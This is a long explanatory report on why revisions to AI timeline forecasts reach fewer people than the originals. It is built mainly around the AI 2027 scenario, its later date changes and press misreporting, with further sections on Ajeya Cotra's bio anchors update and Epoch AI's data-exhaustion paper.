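# Why corrections to published AI forecasts fail to reach their original audience

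## What counts as a correction, and how one arrives

AI forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do. Forecasters revise their numbers often, and the revised number usually reaches fewer people than the first one. The best-known case began on April 3, 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts in 2027. Almost a million people visited the page in its first few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario. On December 31 the group published a blog post, *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which it moved its median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later because it had a better model of how AI speeds up AI research.

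Visitors to a web page don't leave an address, so the group could send the new date only to people who had subscribed to the blog or followed the authors. The forecast's original audience includes those first visitors and everyone who saw the 2027 date through news, posts and citations. How much of that audience a later change can reach, and how it should affect their beliefs, depends partly on the type of change.

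### Error fixes, updates and clarifications

In this report, a correction is any public statement that replaces or fixes an earlier claim. Often nobody made a mistake, although the everyday word suggests that someone did.

An error fix repairs a mistake in the original. In July 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its timelines model; he records the change in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work.)

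An update follows from new evidence or a better model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A clarification responds to other people's misreporting. For example, the group published the *Clarifying* post in January 2026 because the Guardian, the Independent and other papers had compared the group's old most-likely year with a new figure of a different type.

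In practice, a single correction can be of more than one kind. Lifland's second reason for his July change was "downlift" (AI tools slowing programmers down), and that part of the change was an update.

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers to stop relying on the findings, and they should return, as nearly as possible, to what they would have believed had they never read it. After an update, readers should adopt the new number and keep whatever in the original still holds. The 2025 forecast may or may not have been reasonable given the evidence in 2025 (critics argued it wasn't), but the later change to its date doesn't settle that. An error fix is closer to a retraction, though it usually removes one part and leaves the rest in place. A clarification doesn't change the original claim, and readers should discard only somebody else's version of it.

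A retraction succeeds if belief in the claim falls to where it would have been without the claim, whereas an update that moves a forecast from 2030 to 2031 can succeed while leaving nearly all of the old belief in place. Updates also go out of date, which retractions rarely do. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 after all. A reader who had missed every change since April 2025 was therefore closer to that forecast than one who had seen only the December post.

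### Distribution, median, modal year

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution. The forecaster spreads 100% over the years in which an event might happen, and keeps some of it for "never". Here is an invented one for the arrival of AGI, as somebody might have written it at the end of 2026:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
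| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031 | 6% | 62% |
| 2032 | 5% | 67% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 82% |
| After 2040, or never | 18% | 100% |

The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, which is 2027. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The running total stands at 48% when 2029 ends and 56% when 2030 ends, so the median falls about a quarter of the way through 2030, around the end of March. The two figures are three years apart and describe the same belief. (Note that this forecaster also thinks the modal year is probably wrong: 80% of the probability sits elsewhere.)

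Suppose a newspaper prints "2027" from this forecast one year and "2030" from the same forecast the next. Readers will see a three-year delay, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any numbers.

The mode comes earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail on one side only. An event can't arrive before tomorrow, but there is no limit to how late it can be. The AI Futures Project gave a more concrete reason in the weeks after publication. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, none of them belongs in a story of the most likely course of events, because each is less likely than not. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them would push the date back. A scenario has to follow one path, and its writers will tend to pick a date near the mode. Lifland said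 in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50) that the whole team saw 2027 as at least close to the modal year, and that re-dating the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

A third figure, the "arrival date with median parameters", caused much of the trouble with the newspapers. This is the AI Futures Project's term for the date a forecasting model gives when forecasters run it once with every uncertain input set to its own median. It can differ significantly from the median date across thousands of runs with inputs drawn at random. According to the group, the newspapers had compared this figure with the old modal year. Forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement. In January 2026, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's date for the Automated Coder, and about a year and a half earlier for AGI.

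A forecast can be clearly labelled as a median and still depend on an unstated condition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead conceded that they had not been very clear whether their dates were for the world as it will actually go or for one in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They settled on the second. Anyone comparing an old date with a new one therefore has to check that the event, the statistic and the condition match before concluding that the forecaster has changed their mind.

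### Six steps

Say the forecaster's mind has changed. For the change to do any good, the forecaster has to issue a correction; somebody or something has to deliver it to people who saw the original; those people have to notice it, believe it, remember it, and use it in place of the old claim the next time the subject comes up. Some people drop out at each step. Writing each step as a fraction of those who got through the step before, the share of the original audience who end up using the new claim is

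share = i × d × n × b × r × u

where i stands for issued, d for delivered, n for noticed, b for believed, r for remembered and u for used. For a single correction i is simply 1 or 0. Over a forecaster's whole record it is the share of changes of mind that the forecaster bothers to publish.

This example uses invented numbers. A million people saw the original forecast, and the forecaster publishes a correction, so i = 1. The correction reaches 10% of them, half of those notice it, 80% of those believe it, 70% of the believers remember it, and 70% of those use it. About 19,600 people (0.0196 of the million) now use the new date. Rewriting the correction so persuasively that everyone who notices it believes it would raise the figure to 24,500, while getting the original wording to 20% of the audience would raise it to 39,200.

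The product of these fractions can't exceed the smallest one. If only 10% of the audience receives the correction, 90% are left with the old claim even if every other step works perfectly. The smallest fraction also has the most room to improve. Raising belief from 80% to 100% would increase the product by a quarter, while raising delivery from 10% to 100% would increase it tenfold.

The idea is old in the study of persuasion. The social psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps, from exposure to making the new position part of oneself, and a person reaches each step only after getting through all the earlier ones. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares a campaign to a chain, no stronger than its weakest link. The overall success rate is even lower than the weakest step's rate unless everyone gets through all the other steps, because the rates multiply.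 *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* describes how planners of VERB, an American campaign to get children moving, used McGuire's model to keep their expectations modest. They expected some of the audience to drop out at every stage, so the campaign would need very high awareness to produce any measurable effect at the end.

In *Good Arts, Good Mental Health*, Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025) evaluated a four-week advertising campaign in Western Australia that encouraged people to take up the arts for their mental wellbeing. They surveyed 661 adults just after it ended. Of these, 157 (24%) were aware of the message, 77 of those (49%) could say what it meant, 75 of those (97%) agreed with it, and 54 of those (72%) meant to act on it, which is 8% of the sample. Almost everyone who understood the message agreed with it, but the final share was small because most of the sample either hadn't noticed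 the message or couldn't say what it meant.

The same survey has a second number in it that matters for everything that follows. After the questions on awareness and comprehension, the researchers told all 661 people what the message was. Then 42% of the whole sample said that it made them think about doing something. So the same message yields 8% when it has to find its own audience and 42% when a researcher hands it over. (These are stated intentions, gathered within days of the campaign, so both figures are probably generous.)

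Most of what publishers count is delivery, which is easy to confuse with noticing. Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *Examining the exposure-reception-retention link...*. They sent 40 people down a virtual highway past 20 billboards while a headset tracked their eyes, and told half of them to count litter along the road. Everyone passed all 20 billboards, but the litter counters later recalled 2.95 of them on average, while the other half recalled 6.45. Participants almost never recalled a billboard they hadn't looked at. The study is small, and a billboard is not a notice about a forecast. But someone who opens a page for one chart and scrolls past the note above it is in much the same position as the litter counters, and the page's visitor statistics will still include that person.

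People who met a claim in a newspaper usually depend on that newspaper to deliver the correction. In a comment under the forum copy of the *Clarifying* post, one of its authors reported having written to the contact address of each publication concerned. One replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Months later, on October 12, 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 in January of that year. The clarification gives a median of 2028 at the time of the scenario's publication and December 2030 in January 2026. Voss may never have come across the clarification, or may have seen it and preferred the newspapers' version, and the article would look the same either way. More generally, when an old claim reappears, a reader can tell that some step failed but not which one.

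Multiplying the fractions in the formula is valid only if each one describes the people who got through the previous step, but in practice the belief and delivery figures have to come from different studies. The people a correction normally reaches are probably more interested in the subject than the average reader of the original, and may be easier or harder to persuade. The formula also leaves out people who learn of a new date elsewhere, such as from another forecaster, because it covers only the effect of the correction itself.

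### Four formats

A banner is a notice at the top of the original page. Versioning replaces the document with a new numbered, dated version at the same address and keeps the old versions available. A footnote attaches the change to the passage it affects and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. A reissued headline is a new story or post with the revised claim in its title, sent through the same channels as the original. Banners, versioning and footnotes reach only people who return to the page.

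Actual corrections don't always fit one format. On November 22, 2025, *AI 2027* gained a note in its introduction explaining that 2027 had been the authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer. The note sits several paragraphs down, where it is less prominent than a banner but more prominent than a footnote. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later added a line in italics directly beneath that sentence raising the figure to about 75%. The November 2026 update is nearer to a reissued headline, since its full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but it appeared on the group's blog and not on the scenario's own site. Todd (2026) similarly updated a March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, putting the new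 verdict in the title, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody seems to have followed the readers of an AI forecast and asked them a year later what date they remember. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, news and weather, and each kind bears on different steps. The record of revised AI forecasts covers the first step, showing what changed, when, and in which format. Citation records of retracted papers measure the last step, whether authors go on using a claim after the notice, but like the Voss article they leave the cause of failure open. Field trials and platform data measure delivery and noticing, that is, who had a correction on the screen and who opened it. Laboratory experiments measure belief, and sometimes memory. The continued influence effect, in which people go on reasoning from a claim after a correction,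 comes from these experiments. Experiments on revised forecasts measure how far people trust and act on a forecaster who changes the number, which is the nearest thing to an AI update. In both sorts of experiment, researchers usually show the correction to everybody. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of leaflets in doctors' waiting rooms, warns that in such "forced-exposure" research the setting supplies attention that a message would otherwise have to attract. Because d and n are fixed near one, a good laboratory result is closer to the 42% in the Australian survey than to the 8%.

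## AI 2027 and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project has issued all three kinds of correction to *AI 2027* since April 2025 and dated most of them. Few forecasters leave such a full record, and very few have a million readers. If its corrections failed to reach people, carelessness explains only a small part of the failure.

### The year in the title

In the AI 2027 story, an American company builds a "superhuman coder" in early 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. AI research then speeds up, AI passes human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) follows by early 2028. Scott Alexander summarised the plot along these lines in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

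Alexander subtitled his post about AI 2027 "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI begins rapidly improving itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028. They left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was also later than 2027. He suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, one faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible.

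The most likely year in a forecast can still fall early in its distribution, as 2027 does in the first section's invented example. A reader who took the title "AI 2027" to give the expected date came away with the early end of the forecast.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on the scenario's own website, gave later median dates for the superhuman coder: 2030 from Lifland, 2028 from Jurkovic, and 2033 from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulations had produced earlier dates, 2027 or 2028. Lifland chose a later date than his simulations because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. So on the day the scenario came out, none of the three published medians for the superhuman coder, the event that starts its plot, was 2027.

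AI 2027 drew about a million early visitors. The group also counted 166,000 views of an interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and by the middle of 2025 a YouTube video about the scenario had millions. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast that September, said the US vice president, JD Vance, had read the scenario. Her summary of the episode is an early example of how the title could mislead even well-informed people. 80,000 Hours follows the subject closely, and Rodriguez had just interviewed Kokotajlo about it, but the summary says his median was 2027 at publication and then moved to 2029. It was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

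### Repairs to the timeline model

The first edit to the supplement, four days after publication, moved the top of Lifland's range from 2050 to beyond 2050. In a larger edit dated May 7, 2025, Lifland changed both versions of the timeline model in response to feedback. The median date for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one version and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

Lifland didn't announce the update. A pseudonymous computational physicist called titotal, who was then writing a critique of the model, dated the new version's appearance on the site to June 8. Lifland later apologised for updating the forecast quietly. In terms of the six steps, he had issued a correction but delivered it only to people who happened to reopen a technical supplement.

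The critique by titotal came out in mid-2025 and was almost as long as the document it criticised. The simpler version of the forecast's model extended a trend found by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled humans take to do a set of software tasks, then tests which of them an AI can do. An AI with an 80% "time horizon" of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubled it every 4.5 months to find when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that length at ten years of human work.

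Ten working years is about 20,000 hours, which is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, those take about six years and end in 2031. Lifland gave 45% to this steady case. He gave another 45% to a "superexponential" case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months

and finish in the spring of 2028. (The full model also adjusts for cost, speed and unreleased systems, and speeds everything up as AI starts to help with research.)

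That 10% was the main thing titotal criticized. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon and whatever horizon is required. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's forecast still had its peak in 2026 and its median in 2035. The critique by titotal also showed that two curves can fit METR's data about equally well, yet one gives an infinite horizon in 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

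titotal also objected to how the model treated AI's effect on its own development. The model multiplied the pace of research by a factor that began at about 1.1 and rose steeply until the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran the formula back to 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6 times normal, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. titotal suggested keeping human progress constant and letting only AI's contribution grow exponentially.

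This turned out to be close to what the authors had meant to do. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the supplement about a bug in the code. In their example the factor rises from 1.1 to 8.5, and halfway there it should have been

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 ≈ 1.87

but the code computed

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 ≈ 3.06.

The bug made the model's median for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

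The critique also identified problems of presentation. A sidenote in the story, explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027, included a chart with a smooth curve through METR's data. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of the chart with newer AI systems added, to check how the forecast was doing. But the model hadn't produced that curve. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense. The more complicated version of the model also seemed to rely on a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

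Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500. (On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario.) The two agreed with titotal about the chart, promised clearer labels, and dropped one argument for the superexponential curve. The argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo still concluded that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, then struck that out and wrote that it plausibly would. In July he moved his own median.

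The bug and the chart were plainly mistakes, but the choice of curve is harder to classify because it was a judgement about something nobody had measured. Lifland argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so some speeding up is likely in the end. titotal thought this argument far too weak to support the forecast. A reader who wanted to know which parts of the original to stop believing would have had to follow an argument about geometric series, and would have learned only that some of it was off by an amount the authors were still working out.

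The exchange also shows why a forecaster might hesitate to issue a correction. One critic in the discussion thought the supplements made intuitive guesses look like straightforward extrapolation. Lifland conceded that people could come away with the wrong impression and considered adding a disclaimer. He held back partly because he feared that readers outside his own community would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he allowed that this might be motivated reasoning. The disclaimer, added in December 2025, describes the forecast as relying substantially on intuitive judgement, with high uncertainty.

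### Later, then earlier

The group's posts make it possible to follow two people's medians for two events:

| Date | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | | |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
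| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

A blank cell means there is no new figure for that date. In April 2026 the group reported only that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, so the last two AGI dates are the January dates minus a year and a half. The group's posts also differ slightly on Lifland's median for the Automated Coder. The December post gives it as mid-2032, but the April post gives his previous median as early 2032.

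Kokotajlo had changed his forecast much more before he wrote the scenario. The AI Futures Project reconstructs his AGI median as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. The first two are guesses from the probability he gave to 2040. The 2025 moves to later dates were small by comparison, but they were the first that a mass audience had any reason to care about.

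In the September interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo attributed the shift to 2029 mainly to improvements in the group's model. He also mentioned a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed the assistants had sped them up. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts inside AI companies were overestimating how much AI was already helping them. In November he posted on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

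The AI Futures Project ran its old model and its new December model once each with every input at its median, and the date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. It attributed about one more to new parameter values, another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the last to treating computing power for experiments as an input, which the old model hadn't done.

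In the December post, only 0.6 of a year of the five-year delay came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of it came from the forecasters thinking harder about the problem. Some also came from correcting an error in the old model, which had assumed, without the forecasters realising it, that software progress never gets harder to make.

Kokotajlo's own AGI median barely moved that month, from "around 2030" to December 2030. He wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years off, but that he was mostly going with the model. He added that some private information pointed towards shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his own when he looked again in one to three months.

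The AI Futures Project published its next update in April 2026 under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which is shorter than the 4.5 months in the original forecast. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon grows at a constant exponential rate, that second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The group also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks, noting that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release.

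By August the group had a new main method, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, thought that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expected the Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Estimates based on METR's horizons and on company revenue gave nearly the same date, though the group acknowledged that it might have leaned towards familiar answers when choosing inputs. It reported slightly earlier dates overall and somewhat more confidence in them. By November it expected the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all.

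### The January headlines

Between the December model and the April update, the press reported that the forecast date had moved. The AI Futures Project listed four stories with substantial errors. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent referred to a revised "doom timeline", the Daily Mirror said it would reveal exactly how long was left, and Inc reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline.

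Kokotajlo did not predict the end of humanity in 2027. AI 2027 has two endings, and even in the bad one, according to Alexander's launch post, AI might move against humans "as early as 2030". The dates that changed in December were for AI milestones, mainly when AI takes over coding. Some headlines had the wrong event as well as the wrong year.

Several stories that compared the old modal year with the wrong kind of figure also implied that the group had once been confident about 2027, and several mistook the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's own. The Washington Post, which wasn't on the list of four, made the faulty comparison and the mistake about the website.

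The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how this happens even in an article that is quite careful in places. It correctly describes 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for AI to automate coding. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and his estimate of "around 2030". It then compares 2027 with the new model's dates, which put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and calls this a delay of about three years, although 2034 is seven years after 2027. The article contains the information needed to see that the comparison is wrong, but a reader would have to know the difference between a mode and a median and suspect that the article had compared one with the other.

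The website aifuturesmodel.com made it easy to mistake a model run for Kokotajlo's forecast. The dates it first displayed came from a single run with Lifland's median inputs, and a label at the top left of the page said so. But newspapers were writing about Kokotajlo, who expected AGI about four years earlier than Lifland did. A journalist looking for Kokotajlo's current view saw a run based on Lifland's inputs instead. The displayed dates weren't Lifland's own forecast either. His median for AGI, which comes before superintelligence, was January 2035, so the 2034 date displayed for superintelligence can't have been his median.

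The group took some of the blame, calling the comparison wrong "but tricky" because it hadn't reported its new modal year or its old medians very prominently. This is fair, though perhaps a little generous to the group. The old medians were public, but they were in a blog post, a supplement and remarks on social media, and the January post seems to have been the first to list them together. The December announcement had also described a "roughly 3-5 year shift in our median" for full coding automation, which in context meant the model with Lifland's inputs. Since publication, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, and a journalist could hardly have learned either number from the announcement.

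Smaller outlets followed on January 7, with TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), which called Kokotajlo a leading AI doomsayer. Shorter versions of the story also left out details. The Independent's bullet-point version reported Kokotajlo as saying that AI was progressing more slowly than anticipated, but omitted his remark that the dates had been later than 2027 from the start.

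This case complicates the idea that a revision always reaches fewer people than the first claim. The revision made new headlines in national newspapers, which forecasters can rarely arrange themselves, and some of the readers had presumably seen the 2027 date the year before. But the wrong number spread. A prominent doomsayer's retreat makes a better news story than a shift in his median from 2028 to late 2030.

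The headlines were also out of date within about three months, when the April update brought Kokotajlo's AGI median forward to about mid-2029. Someone who had read Alexander's launch post in April 2025 and nothing since would have remembered 2028 for AGI, about a year too early, and someone who had gone by the title would have been about two years too early. Someone who had received a correction and come away with 2034 as Kokotajlo's AGI date, as Voss did, would have been about five years too late, the largest error of the three.

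It is unclear how many outlets reported the move back. It could have made a second news story, since the same forecaster had reversed direction in a few months and given reasons. Yet in October, six months after the April update and two months after the August one, Voss was still presenting 2034 as Kokotajlo's current date.

### What the authors changed, and what a visitor finds

The group made some of its changes on the pages that people had originally read. The first was the foreword note about the modal year, added in November 2025, before the newspaper stories. After the stories, the group switched the default display on aifuturesmodel.com to Kokotajlo's inputs. In January it added a link to the clarification near the top of the December post, and repeated it further down where the post compares the old and new models. The clarification now opens with a note sending readers to the April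 update, in which the group said it was tentatively planning to revise its forecasts every quarter. It has more or less kept to this plan, though the next two updates came late, in August and November, with "Q2.5" and "Q3.5" in their titles.

The page at ai-2027.com is still called AI 2027, and its foreword begins by predicting that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The page has a short note about dates, but readers who want more have to go to the supplements. As of August 2026, the timelines supplement began with two dated notes, one about the May 2025 changes and one linking to the December model. Below them, a table showed the April and May medians in adjacent rows, and remarks such as "edited Dec 2025 to add" marked new material throughout the text. The supplement is an honest record of the changes, but readers have to work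 through a long technical document to find out what its authors no longer think.

Each page links to whatever replaced it at the time, so a reader who starts from the December post can follow links to the January clarification and then the April update, but still has to find the August and November ones. The supplement's link to aifuturesmodel.com stays useful longer, because the AI Futures Project updates that site when its model changes. The group also published the scenario as a PDF, and a copy saved in July 2025 has the old foreword, with no paragraph about modal years. In March 2026 the group's About page was still advertising a tabletop exercise that begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder, although Kokotajlo's median for the somewhat easier Automated Coder was then late 2029. The exercise's start date is not a forecast, but it is another place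 where 2027 kept appearing.

### Keeping the name

The title was the most visible thing the authors could have changed. The critic titotal objected that the scenario wasn't the median forecast of any of its authors, and that after the May 2025 repairs even their own model gave dates years later than the story did. titotal attributed the scenario's success to a compelling story combined with research that looked rigorous. On that view, much of its persuasiveness came from the year in the title, while the qualifications were where few people would look.

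Lifland answered that although the repaired models had medians of 2029 and 2030, they still gave something like a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, which is plenty for a story meant to be taken seriously. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he made a related point about the goals that the AIs end up with in the scenario. The authors gave those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and any other choice would have been unlikely too.

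This is a good defence of writing a story set in 2027, but a weaker defence of the title, because it concerns what the authors were entitled to say, and the complaint is about what readers would hear. The AIs' goals appear deep in a long text, surrounded by explanation, while the year appears on its own in every link and headline, so people who never open the page still learn it. Alexander's subtitle about 2028 addressed this problem, but it was on a blog post rather than on the scenario.

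But renaming the scenario would also have caused problems. By the time Kokotajlo's median had reached 2030, everybody knew and cited the work as *AI 2027*, and the story inside would still have been set in 2027. If the authors had renamed it *AI 2030* in January 2026, they would have faced complaints by April that the new date was too late. By November 2026, the group expected its intelligence explosion in 2027, and the old name fit better than it had all year. That doesn't settle whether the name misled people in April 2025, when the authors' medians were all later than 2027. It does suggest that a date that changes this often shouldn't be in a title.

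Nobody appears to have measured how many of the original readers saw any of these revisions. The AI Futures Project has published visitor numbers for the scenario's first weeks, but visits to a later page wouldn't distinguish returning readers from new ones. The overlap was probably small. In replies to readers on its blog, the group said that it hadn't been targeting as wide an audience with the December model as with *AI 2027*, and that the scenario's format, a small website with a story and interactive diagrams, had worked far better than expected. The first date was part of that story, but the later ones appeared in posts about doubling times and parameter estimates, which most of the story's readers would have had no reason to open.

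## Four other revised AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project used several routes to revise *AI 2027*, so it is hard to say what any one of them achieved. Four other forecasters each used mainly one route. Ajeya Cotra wrote a new forum post. The research group Epoch AI replaced a paper with a new version at the same address. Geoffrey Hinton answered a newspaper's questions, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a new essay on the same site as his old one.

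### Cotra's second post

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, on September 18 of that year. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, using biological comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then worked out when somebody could afford that much. Her forecast was for "transformative AI", which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She took that to mean an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

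The post was a request for feedback. Cotra asked readers not to share the draft widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Twitter, because it might contain errors and didn't represent her employer's official view. It became famous anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. ("Bio anchors" is the usual name for the report.)

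On August 2, 2022, Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, in which she gave her 2020 figures as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her new figures were 35% by 2036 and a median of about 2040.

The 2020 report already included 2040 as a possible median. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a forum critique that tabulates the report's numbers, lists a median of 2090 under conservative assumptions, 2050 as the best guess, and 2040 under aggressive assumptions. So Cotra had moved to the early end of her published range, but people who remembered only "2050" would not have known that.

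Part of the revision came from a change in the event Cotra was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because those systems would quickly help build the rest. If human researchers would need ten more years to get from that point to an AI scientist, a field moving ten times as fast would need one year.

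She also fixed an error. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model had effective computation growing about 3.6 times a year, and at that pace a factor of 9.4 takes

ln 9.4 / ln 3.6 ≈ 1.7 years.

Very roughly, a sixth of the ten-year move came from a mistake and the rest from new evidence and changed judgement. "2050 to 2040" doesn't separate the two. Cotra also said she thought she had an incentive to update sluggishly, because a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier reasoning.

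The update spread quickly among people who already followed the subject. LessWrong put out an audio version, and *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) linked to the post from the Effective Altruism Forum a day after it appeared. In a comment, Yonatan Cale asked for the word "median" in the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman replied that the original title had included the word, but it was dropped because the forum's front page cuts titles to a single line and "2040" no longer fit.

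The 2022 update is harder to find from the original post. A March 2025 copy of *Draft report on AI timelines* has no note in its text about the change. An automatic list below the text shows more than a hundred later posts that link to the post, ranked by readers' votes, and the update comes sixth. A visitor could find the update there, but would need to know that it replaces the number they had just read.

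In 2026, Astral Codex Ten, which had written about the report before, gave both the original forecast, centred on the 2050s, and Cotra's 2022 revision to 2040. By 2026, 2040 looked late too. The report had assumed that better training methods would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was nearer 200%. John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030, so even readers who had seen Cotra's correction had a date ten years later than this estimate.

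### Epoch's paper at the same address

Epoch AI, which studies trends in the computing power and data used in AI, published *Will we run out of ML data?* in 2022. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in existence, and projected that AI developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

"Before 2026" was the cautious end of the estimate. The median dates for running out of high-quality text were mid-2024 by one method and early 2024 by the other, and both 90% intervals ended in 2025. The group also gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040.

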